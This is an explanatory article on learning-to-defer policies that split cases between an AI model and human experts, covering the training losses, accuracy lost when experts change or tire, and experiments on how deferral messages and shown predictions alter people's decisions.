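# Deferral policies when human decision-makers change after deployment

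## What is a deferral policy, and what does it assume about people?

A deferral policy is a rule that assigns each case to either an AI model or a human expert, depending on which is more likely to be right. The model or the expert then decides the case alone, whereas in the more familiar arrangement a model gives advice and a person makes every decision. In content moderation, for example, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* how Facebook and other platforms let an algorithm filter the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and leave the rest to human moderators.

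An engineer could write a deferral policy by hand, but most research concerns learning to defer (L2D), in which the policy is trained on records of experts' past decisions and the true answers. Those records come from particular people working under particular conditions, and the policy stays in use after both have changed.

### A service that reads 1,000 chest X-rays

In this example, a hospital service has to decide whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays shows a certain abnormality. The figures are made up.

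| Kind of film | Number | Model right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 96% (672 films) | 92% (644 films) |
| Hard | 300 | 75% (225 films) | 88% (264 films) |

The model alone gets 897 films right (89.7%), and the expert alone gets 908 (90.8%). If a policy leaves the routine films to the model and sends the hard ones to the expert, the model gets 672 right and the expert gets 264, for a total of 936 (93.6%). Researchers use the term complementarity when a team is more accurate than either member alone. The policy's coverage, the share of cases the model decides without an expert, is 70%.

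The gain comes from the expert and the model having different weaknesses, not from the expert being slightly better overall. If she read both kinds of film better than the model, the most accurate policy would send her every film, and the team would do no better than she does alone.

### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow was already studying classifiers that can abstain. In that tradition, the model declines to answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, and the method doesn't consider what happens to the case afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) brought that next step into the problem and named the approach learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. A confidence threshold would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse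 at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty and leave the doctor to handle illnesses she knows well.

They also proved that learning to defer reduces to abstention with a fixed penalty per abstention if the expert's loss is the same on every case. Learning to defer therefore improves on abstention only when the expert's accuracy varies across kinds of cases, and a policy that relies on this variation can perform worse when the variation changes.

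Their experiments show this mechanism with simulated decision-makers. In one, the task was to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and a second classifier with access to one extra fact about each defendant stood in for the human. In one condition, the experimenters made this second classifier unreliable by flipping 30% of its answers on defendants younger than average. The trained policy deferred less often on the younger defendants and more often on the older ones. At each rate of deferral, the policy and the simulated decision-maker were together more accurate than a team using ordinary abstention.

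### The loss, the rule and a way to train it

To train a policy one needs a score for the whole team. Write $x$ for the case, $y$ for the true answer, $m$ for the expert's answer and $h(x)$ for the model's. The policy $r(x)$ equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it stays with the model. The team loss that Mozannar and Sontag use is the expected rate of errors, counting only the errors of whoever decided:

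$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\cdot\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\cdot\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the X-ray service the model makes 28 errors on the routine films and the expert makes 36 on the hard ones, so the team loss is 64 in 1,000, or 0.064. An operator who pays for the expert's time can add a fee to the second term.

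The policy that minimises this loss is simple to state. Defer when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_{k}P(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on a case like $x$. The right side is the chance that the most likely answer, given the model's input, is correct. No model can do better from the same input, but an expert can, because she may have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history.

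The team loss is no use for training directly, because it counts errors. A small adjustment to the model's parameters usually leaves the count where it was, and gradient-based training gets no signal about which way to go. The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum gives the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag supplied the first one with that guarantee for problems with more than two possible answers. Their trick is to treat "defer" as one more answer. A network that chooses among $K$ diagnoses gets $K+1$ outputs, and the usual softmax step turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. If $q_y$ is the share on the true answer and $q_\perp$ the share on deferral, the loss on one past case is

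$$-\log q_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp(x)$$

The first term rewards the network for raising the share of the true answer. The second rewards it for raising the share of deferral, but only on cases the expert got right. On cases the expert got wrong, only the first term remains, so the network trains as an ordinary classifier would.

At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability divided by $1+P(m=y\mid x)$, and the share of deferral is $P(m=y\mid x)$ divided by the same number. Using the same divisor doesn't change which is larger, so the minimum gives the right rule. For example, if we treat all the hard films as alike, the likelier diagnosis gets 0.75/1.88, about 0.40, and deferral gets 0.88/1.88, about 0.47, so the film goes to the expert. On a routine film, the diagnosis gets 0.96/1.92 = 0.50 and deferral gets 0.92/1.92, about 0.48, so the model keeps it.

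The expert enters this loss through a single yes-or-no fact per case, whether she was right.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, and results in practice can be worse. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) calls the extra-answer construction the dominant way to train model and policy in one step, and lists its faults. With several experts, the loss gains a term for each one who was right. If six of eight were right, the case gets seven times the weight it would in ordinary training. Such cases tend to be easy ones, far from the boundary where the choice between model and expert matters. The paper also credits earlier work with finding that the model can be undertrained even with one expert. These problems can arise even if the people never change, so a disappointing deferral system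 may have a training problem, a staffing problem, or both.

### Training the model and the policy together or in turn

Minimising the surrogate loss trains the model and the policy jointly. The alternative is two-stage training, which fits the model first, then freezes it and learns only the policy. A common way to learn the policy is to train another predictor for whether the expert will err, and to defer whenever her predicted chance of error is lower than the model's.

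The argument for joint training is that a limited model should not be fitted to cases the expert handles anyway. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with made-up data that fall into two groups and a model that can only draw straight boundaries. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained by itself is fitted to both groups and may well separate neither, whereas a model trained with the policy can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the other. In 200 simulated versions of a similar set-up, joint training beat the two-stage method by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only at a setting that excludes every case the expert gets right from the model's training. At the other settings they tried, the two methods tied. Joint training also did better when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on half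 the categories, it reached 70.1% against 62.3%.

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, report evidence that joint training is better in principle. The same evidence shows two-stage training doing better when experts have labelled only part of the data, since the model can still learn from all of it. Two-stage training is also often the only option. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that practical applications frequently start from a fixed, pre-trained predictor, as is presumably the case for a hospital that buys its model from a vendor.

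The choice between two-stage and joint training matters more once people change. After two-stage training, only the policy depends on the old expert's record, so the model still predicts as well as before. After joint training, the model is weak on the cases where that expert was strong. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* about payment fraud, where a model screens thousands of purchases a day and human analysts review a small fraction. If the analysts become unavailable for a while, a jointly trained model cannot take over their cases, because its training neglected them. Madras and colleagues had suggested a partial fix: blocking the policy's training signal from reaching the model, so that the model remains a good predictor on its own. Leitão and colleagues point out that Madras and colleagues showed no results for this fix.

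### What the training records take for granted

Both training methods use records that each contain a case, its true answer and the expert's decision. From these, the policy has to estimate $P(m=y\mid x)$, the expert's chance of being right given the case. This estimate doesn't account for who is reading the film, how long she has been at work, what the model has already done or how many films are waiting. Leaving those things out is harmless only if they stay as they were when the records were made. Madras and colleagues state this assumption when they define the decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box".

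The original experiments could hardly have exposed the problem. For their chest X-ray tests, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert whose probability of being right depends on whether the film shows a support device, a sign that the patient has a medical history the expert may know. This simulated expert never resigns or gets tired, and cannot react to the presence of a model. Leitão and colleagues argued early on that the assumptions fail with real staff. Their short workshop paper reasons from how fraud detection works and reports no measurements, so it identifies the weak points but doesn't show how much each one matters.

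Punzi and colleagues write that the labels should ideally come from the same person who will later work with the system. Madras and colleagues suggested that a model trained on some decision-makers might generalise to others, because research had found common tendencies among them. Their simulations did not test this. The 2020 paper's closest approximation to real people uses a set of everyday images, each with about fifty crowdworkers' labels, and draws one label per image at random. The resulting "expert" is right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. These figures describe an average annotator and may not match any actual one. Likewise, a policy trained on a department's pooled records fits each radiologist only to the extent that the radiologists resemble one another.

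Then there is accuracy, which has to hold steady on each kind of case and not merely overall. A radiologist who gets better at routine films and worse at hard ones can keep her overall score while the policy goes on sending her exactly the films she now misreads. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most work on learning to defer still treats the expert's reliability as fixed. Their correction to the optimal rule is to put a time index on the expert's side:

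$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_{k}P(y=k\mid x)$$

The right-hand side has no $t$ because the diagnostic task is assumed to stay the same. The weakness of an ordinary policy is that it uses a historical average of the left-hand side to decide who reads today's film. It therefore keeps sending the 300 hard films to the expert even if her accuracy on them has fallen below 88%, and the number of extra errors depends on how far it has fallen.

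The records also have to describe how people behave once the AI is in use. In the X-ray service, the 88% may well come from a time when the expert read every film without a model. After deployment, she sees only the films that the model has passed on, and she knows it. In fraud detection, the analysts even see the model's score while they review a purchase. Learning to defer doesn't represent any of the reasons Leitão and colleagues list for why decision-makers may change: they learn new concepts, revise their beliefs, or respond to outside influences.

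The rule also leaves out time. It assigns each case separately to whoever is most likely to get it right, so an analyst who is better than everyone else at everything would receive every case. Operators can cap the number of cases a person receives. In their X-ray tests, Mozannar and Sontag ranked the films by how strongly the network favoured deferral and sent only the top share to the expert. This limits how many films she gets but doesn't account for how long each one takes, and 300 hard films in a row probably take longer than 300 from the ordinary mix. The expert may also be unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out that experts differ in availability as well as accuracy, and that workload makes both fluctuate.

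Finally, training requires the true answer and the expert's decision for every case, but a deferral system in use does not record both for every case. Where a decision affects what happens next, some true answers are never known. A shop does not learn whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent, for example. This is called the selective labels problem. Some of the expert's decisions are also missing by design, since only the model reads the 700 routine films. Mozannar and Sontag proposed filling such gaps by using the cases the expert did label to predict where she would have erred on the others. In their image test, this gave 96.3% team accuracy, against 95.1% for the two-stage method, but they had randomly chosen which images the expert labelled. Leitão and colleagues object that a system in use does not choose cases at random. Fraud analysts review the purchases on which the model is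 least confident, and their record on those is a poor guide to the rest. Leitão and colleagues conclude that learning to defer cannot be added to a service that already defers, or retrained on the records it generates once in use.

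## How much accuracy is lost when the expert changes?

If the expert changes while the model and the deferral policy stay the same, the team's accuracy changes only on deferred cases. Some of the loss on those cases occurs because the new expert is weaker, and reassigning cases cannot recover it. The rest occurs because the policy still assigns cases as if the old expert were there, and an updated policy would avoid it. An operator deciding whether to retrain the policy needs to know how large this avoidable loss is.

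### Splitting the loss

Write $p(x)$ for the old expert's chance of being right on a case like $x$, $q(x)$ for the expert's chance after the change, and $a(x)$ for the model's chance. Call $D$ the set of cases the policy defers, those with $p(x)\geq a(x)$. After the change, $q$ takes the place of $p$ inside $D$ and nothing else moves, so

$$\text{total drop}=\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-q(x))\cdot\mathbb{1}[x\in D]\big]$$

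The average accuracy loss covers all cases, and the loss is zero on those the model keeps. If accuracy falls by 10 points on the fifth of cases the model defers, the team's accuracy falls by 2 points.

A policy trained on the new expert would give each case to the better of the two, and the team would be right with probability $\max(q(x),a(x))$. The old policy does equally well wherever the better decision-maker is still the same. Wherever the better decision-maker has switched, the old policy picks the worse one and loses the gap between them. If $S$ is the set of cases where this has happened,

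$$\text{avoidable loss}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|q(x)-a(x)|\cdot\mathbb{1}[x\in S]\big]$$

The set $S$ can include deferred cases where the model is now more accurate than the expert, and cases the model keeps where the expert is now more accurate. Subtracting the avoidable loss from the total drop leaves $\mathbb{E}[\max(p,a)]-\mathbb{E}[\max(q,a)]$, the fall in the best accuracy any policy could reach. This difference is negative if the expert has improved.

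The derivation applies the optimal rule of Mozannar and Sontag twice, once to the old expert and once to the new one. It holds the model fixed and weights all errors equally.

### A weaker replacement and an improved expert

Suppose the radiologist in the X-ray service leaves, and her replacement is right on 70% of the hard films and no better than the model on the routine ones. The replacement gets 210 of the 300 hard films right, compared with her predecessor's 264, so the team's accuracy falls from 93.6% to 88.2%, which is lower than the model's accuracy alone (89.7%).

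The best policy is to send this replacement no films, because the model is more accurate than she is on the hard ones, getting 75% right. Of the 5.4 points lost, 3.9 come from the weaker expert and 1.5 from outdated routing. Switching off deferral would recover 15 correct readings per thousand films, but the other 39 would stay lost unless the hospital trains her, hires someone else or improves the model. If the hospital had trained its model to rely on the old expert, and the model got only 65% of the hard films right, the replacement would still be more accurate on them and changing the routing would recover nothing.

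In the opposite case, the original radiologist stays and her accuracy on routine films rises from 92% to 98%. She is now more accurate than the model on both routine and hard films, so the best policy would send her every film and get 686 + 264 = 950 right. The old policy still sends her only the hard ones.

| Change | Old policy, before | Old policy, after | Best policy, after | Avoidable loss |
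|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement right on 70% of hard films | 93.6% | 88.2% | 89.7% | 1.5 points |
| Expert improves to 98% on routine films | 93.6% | 93.6% | 95.0% | 1.4 points |

The two changes cause almost equal avoidable losses, but an operator watching team accuracy would notice only the first. The expert's new records would not reveal the second either, because they contain no routine films. It is less clear whether the operator should act on the improvement. The expert would have to read 700 more films to get 14 more right, or 50 films for each error avoided. If the operator valued her time at more than 2 points of accuracy per film, the old policy would still be best.

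### Small changes and narrow margins

The routing goes out of date only when a change reverses the ranking of expert and model. On the hard films, the original radiologist leads the model by 13 points. If her accuracy there slips from 88% to 80%, the team loses 24 films per thousand, but retraining would change nothing because the policy is still the best available. Below 75%, each further point she drops loses three films that the model would have got right. On the routine films, she trails the model by 4 points, so the team gains nothing from her first 4 points of improvement but could gain seven films from each point after that.

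Mou and colleagues call such a reversal over time a "temporal crossing" and show that tracking an expert's accuracy improves routing only if a crossing occurs. Their chest X-ray experiment suggests that this condition can be hard to meet. They took the pattern of residents' performance over a working week from a fatigue study and scaled it to the range measured for real radiologists, which was 0.695 to 0.885 in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of diseased patients caught and the share of healthy patients cleared). Drift within that range was too small to change the deferral decision over the week. They therefore amplified it until the simulated expert's accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 1, and they describe the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of how radiologists perform. The chest X-ray gains they report from adapting to drift thus apply to an expert whose accuracy varies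 far more than that of the real radiologists.

Treating all hard films as alike makes the threshold look sharper than it would be in practice. Suppose instead that the expert's lead over the model varies evenly from 0 to 26 points across the 300 hard films, which keeps the average at 13. If she gets 5 points worse on every film, the model becomes more accurate than she is on the 58 or so films where her lead was under 5 points. The average gap on those films is 2.5 points, so the avoidable loss is about 1.4 films out of a total drop of 15. If she gets 10 points worse, twice as many films switch and the average gap doubles, so the avoidable loss is about 5.8 films out of a total drop of 30. When the change is small, most of the loss comes from the expert being weaker, not from the routing.

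Deferring to an expert who is only slightly more accurate than the model gains little while she stays and can lose a lot if someone much less accurate replaces her. Suppose the model were right on 87% of the hard films, one percentage point less than the expert. Deferring them all would give the service three more correct readings per thousand films. If a replacement who is right on 70% then took over, the team would make 54 more errors per thousand films, 51 of which it could avoid by leaving the hard films to the model. A fee on deferral gives some protection because it keeps such cases with the model.

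Experts and models can perform similarly overall but differ widely on some cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with several algorithms on chest X-rays, taking the majority vote of five radiologists as the true answer and using three others to measure individual performance. It found no significant difference overall. But on a subset that made up 29.6% of the sample, the radiologists did better than every algorithm on a standard measure of how well yes-or-no answers match the truth. Every algorithm called every patient in that subset positive, while the radiologists correctly cleared a sizable share of them. If a replacement radiologist were equally good on average but lacked this strength, much of the reason to defer would be gone.

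### How much do real experts differ?

People who decide similar cases differently may differ in skill, or only in preference, meaning how much suspicion they think justifies a positive diagnosis. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) criticise the usual practice of attributing all such differences to preference. They develop a way to separate preference from skill when cases are assigned more or less at random, and apply it to radiologists. Both matter for a deferral policy. A replacement with the same skill but a lower threshold for calling a film abnormal will be right more often on diseased patients and less often on healthy ones, and this alone can change whether the radiologist or the model is more accurate on some kinds of film.

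*Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* reports a small comparison of three radiologists reading chest CT scans for tuberculosis, in which the differences between them were mixed.

| Years of experience | Tuberculosis cases caught | Patients without it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| 15 | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| 22 | 83.6% | 62.8% |

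The radiologist with 22 years of experience caught the most tuberculosis but also raised the most false alarms. If every error counts the same, the radiologist with 8 years is more accurate than the one with 22 when fewer than about 64% of patients have the disease. A hospital that considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm could still reasonably prefer the one with 22. The radiologist with 15 years caught fewer cases than the one with 8 and raised more false alarms. Three radiologists are too few to establish how experience affects skill in general, but they are enough to show that an operator shouldn't estimate $q(x)$ from a CV.

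The worked example's fall from 88% to 70% is large but plausible if a novice takes over. In the pilot study *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists with up to ten years in their post detected 72.2% of the suspicious cases (95% interval 59.0 to 85.4). Trainees, who had been reading mammograms for seven months on average, detected 53.3% (39.0 to 67.7). The 19-point gap is uncertain because the intervals overlap and only this measure, of the five compared by experience, differed significantly. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they cleared healthy women, so a trainee might be an adequate replacement for some kinds of case and a poor one for others.

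Swapping one experienced reader for another looks much safer in breast screening. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women screened from 2012 to 2014 and 192 readers at 22 English centres. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones. When two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the difference in their accuracy can't exceed their rate of disagreement. On later screens, the average accuracy gap within a pair was therefore at most 2.8 percentage points.

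This reassuring figure depends on the large number of healthy women whose films almost any reader would clear. Among women who turned out to have cancer, agreement was only about 90%, which allows an average gap of up to 10 points. A deferral policy tends to send the expert difficult films, so the figure for women with cancer is probably the better guide. A 10-point gap would be smaller than the 13-point lead in the X-ray example but larger than a lead of 4. The readers were also a select group, since the trial behind the data required each to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

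Quinn and colleagues found that readers agreed less when one or both had a high recall rate, and different high-recall readers appeared to recall different additional women. If these readers differed from their colleagues only in having a lower threshold for recall, they would probably add roughly the same women, the next most suspicious ones. So differences in preference are unlikely to be the full explanation.

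The accuracy gap between people can also depend on the information available. In *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes*, radiologists did better than other clinicians at finding bone infection on the first X-ray. The other clinicians gained significantly more than radiologists from seeing later X-rays, on which the damage is more obvious. A service that replaces a radiologist with a non-radiologist might therefore lose a good deal of accuracy on first X-rays and less on later ones.

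By contrast, *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* reports no significant difference among ten physicians (p = 0.73) on nine CT scans with cancers that the emergency department had missed. Each physician found two to four of them, and the paper attributes the misses to the scans rather than the readers. That may be right for cases that are hard for everyone. But with nine scans, each scan changes a physician's measured accuracy by 11 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a difference large enough to reverse a deferral decision.

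### Replacement, learning, tiredness and reaction to the AI

The formulas represent every change as a move from $p$ to $q$, but the causes of change differ in when they take effect and how visible they are.

Replacement is the easiest change to pinpoint in time, because the operator knows when one person left and another started. Accuracy can change abruptly on that day, rising on some kinds of case and falling on others. Replacement is also the change most likely to exceed a wide margin, particularly if a novice takes over.

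Experts learn gradually. If an expert improves on cases she already receives, the team's accuracy rises without any change to the policy. If she improves on cases the model keeps, the team doesn't benefit, which is the hidden loss in the second worked example. Experts can also lose skills they no longer practise, so the old policy slowly gets worse, with no obvious date on which to retrain it.

Tiredness varies within a day, so it can cause avoidable errors even if nothing has changed since the training records were made. Suppose the radiologist's 88% accuracy on hard films is an average of 96% on the first 200 and 72% on the last 100. The policy's estimate of her average is correct, but the model would get three more of those last 100 films right than she does.

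How often people vary this much is uncertain. Mou and colleagues looked for such changes among 2,571 crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 everyday images, and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half of the session to the second. Half of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. The researchers then replayed the real answers of three workers with clear patterns of drift to compare a policy that adapted to the drift with a fixed one. The adaptive policy did better by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These figures give a rough idea of the avoidable loss with real people, but the three workers were chosen because they varied an unusual amount, and labelling everyday images takes no special expertise.

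The fourth kind of change, the expert's reaction to the AI, can affect the whole staff from the day of deployment. The best field evidence comes from a service where the AI advises radiologists but doesn't decide cases itself. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. Some still rejected about half of the flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. These rates measure disagreement with the AI, so they show that behaviour changed but not whether accuracy rose or fell.

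An experiment with 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases measured accuracy by comparing the radiologists' answers with those of an expert panel. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that average accuracy was 90.1% without AI advice and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more from the advice. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists from the same research project and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how the advice would affect a radiologist. An operator would therefore have to measure each expert's reaction after deployment.

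## Do experts judge differently once the AI is part of their work?

Researchers usually evaluate a deferral policy without having anyone work under it. They collect the model's and the expert's answers to the same cases separately, then calculate how accurate the team would have been if the policy had chosen between them. The calculation is right only if an expert who receives a deferred case decides it as she would have before the AI was introduced. Two experiments have tested this assumption, one with members of the public looking at wildlife photographs and one with hospital clinicians. In both, the AI's involvement changed what people decided.

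Deferral can give the expert information to react to, even though she never has to weigh the model's answer against her own. She usually knows that the model has passed the case on, and she can infer something about the case from that. In some services she also sees the model's score, as fraud analysts do.

An expert who sees a prediction may follow it even when other information in front of her shows that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where she acts on a wrong recommendation. The paper also reviews research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse. This is a concern for deferral because deferred cases tend to be the difficult ones.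 The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

### Wildlife photographs with four different messages

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photograph showed an animal, and about seven in ten did not. Their policy deferred the photographs on which the model's score fell in an unreliable middle range, about 1% of the total. The model was right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs and 97.8% of the rest.

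They then recruited 198 people online, told them about the AI, gave them ten practice photographs and asked each person to judge 80 deferred ones. The researchers picked these 80 so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

| Message with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
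| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

In the paper's pooled averages, telling people about the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing them the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both differences were significant. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder once they could infer that a photograph was difficult, but they didn't record how long anyone spent on each photograph, so this is a guess.

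Showing people a prediction that was right half the time did harm on balance. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. This happened because people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. With no message, people already agreed with the model about 70% of the time when it was right, so a correct prediction could change only the other 30% of answers. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it about 45% of the time, which left 55% of answers for the prediction to change.

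A gain of 5.1 out of 30 and a loss of 8.7 out of 55 are both about one in six. So people were apparently no more easily swayed by wrong predictions than by right ones, and the wrong ones had a larger effect because there were more correct answers to overturn than incorrect ones to fix. The prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points when people had low confidence in their answers, but by only 4.5 points when they had high confidence.

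These figures give a rough rule for whether to show the prediction on a deferred case. If the model is right on a share $a$ of deferred cases, showing its prediction changes accuracy by

$$5.1\,a-8.7\,(1-a)$$

percentage points, which is positive only if $a$ is above about 63%. The model in this study was below that on the photographs it deferred. A good policy defers where the model is weak, so it tends to select the very cases on which its prediction is most likely to do harm. The threshold would differ for another task, and for experts whose mistakes overlap less with the model's.

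The experiment is an imperfect test of behaviour before and after an AI arrives. Participants who saw no message had still heard about the AI and practised with it, and they saw the other three messages in the same session, so the 58.4% doesn't quite measure people working without AI. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets, other uses or people with more expertise. When they gave the survey to two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs, the deferral message helped both, but the other results followed a slightly different pattern.

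### Clinicians and a model that withholds some of its answers

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each is treated differently, so the clinicians made three separate decisions per patient. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

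Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see "the model **defers** to you" in place of some predictions. Using the patients' true diagnoses, they withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. No real policy could identify errors this well, but the purpose was to study how clinicians respond to a deferral, not how well a policy chooses what to defer.

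The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would withhold the prediction. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. A missed treatment is a failure to treat a condition the patient has, and an unneeded treatment is one for a condition the patient doesn't have.

| | No AI | Predictions shown, mostly wrong | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
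| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Clinicians showed clear automation bias when they saw the predictions. Their accuracy fell by 12 points (p < 0.001), and they made significantly more errors of both kinds. The intervals still overlap, probably because they include differences between patients and conditions that affect all three columns alike.

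Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the no-AI baseline, but missed treatments stayed 11 points above baseline (p < 0.05). The difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% was not significant. The reported tests also do not establish that 55% is better than 50%, because they compare each AI group only with the no-AI baseline. Every clinician treated the three patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness may also account for some of the difference from baseline.

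The best-supported result is the change in the kind of error. An operator who monitored only accuracy could easily miss it, and it matters because Jabbour and colleagues consider undertreatment potentially more harmful than overtreatment in these patients. They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. Alternatively, the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more readily as the cause of the patient's illness.

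Previous experience with clinical decision support tools seemed to make a difference. Among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used one in practice, missed treatments were 13 points higher under deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments were only 2 points higher, and accuracy recovered fully. Jabbour and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory and ran no significance tests because the groups were too small. The experienced group also included more men, older people and physicians. Profession alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians as a whole and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But the survey asked about decision support tools in general, which need not involve AI, so it isn't clear what kind of tools the experienced clinicians had used.

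### Why the two experiments disagree

In these studies, showing people a wrong prediction made them less accurate. The results differ when the AI defers and shows nothing. Deferring improved accuracy by 3.5 points in the wildlife experiment, but in the clinical experiment accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians also missed more treatments when the AI deferred.

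Jabbour and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much of the AI's output remained visible. The wildlife task had one question, so a deferral hid all of the AI's output. A clinician might see a high score for pneumonia, a low one for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and a deferral on heart failure, and could treat the missing score as information. This explanation fits the finding that clinicians missed more treatments when predictions were withheld, but did not choose more unneeded ones.

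The participants also differed. Members of the public were right 58% of the time on a visual search task, so they had plenty to gain from looking harder. Clinicians may already have been trying their hardest, and more effort doesn't necessarily help with an ambiguous diagnosis. The clinicians rated the cases as slightly more difficult under deferral (1.27 on average, against 1.17 without AI), so they seem to have understood that the cases were hard without benefiting from it.

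A third possibility is that the baselines aren't equivalent. Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' unaided performance before introducing the AI. Bondi and colleagues measured participants' unaided performance on photographs mixed in with others that came with AI messages. If just having an AI involved makes people less careful, only the clinical study could have detected it.

Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from the data which of them matters. The number of questions per case is probably the most useful guide for an operator. A service that asks one yes-or-no question about each film resembles the wildlife task, while one that reports several findings per film and defers on some of them resembles the clinical study.

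Suppose the radiologist in the X-ray service reacted to deferral as one group or the other did. If her accuracy on her 300 hard films rose by 3.5 points, the team would read 10 or 11 more films correctly, and its accuracy would rise from 93.6% to about 94.7%. If her accuracy fell by 7 points, the team would read 21 fewer films correctly, and its accuracy would fall to 91.5%. She would still be better than the model on these films, so no change in routing would help, but the team would beat the radiologist working alone by only 7 films per thousand instead of 28.

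In principle the deferral rule can take account of such reactions. If $s$ is what the expert sees when a case reaches her, such as a notice of deferral or the model's score, the policy should defer when

$$P(m_s=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_{k}P(y=k\mid x)$$

where $m_s$ is the expert's answer after seeing $s$. Ordinary training records can't supply the left-hand side, because they date from before anyone saw $s$. An operator would have to run a trial period and measure it. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) treats human decision-makers as changeable from the outset and relates them to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose deployment shifts the data they are meant to predict. That theory generally relies on assumptions of convexity and smoothness, and it is an open question how well these describe a clinician's reaction to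 the words "the model defers to you".

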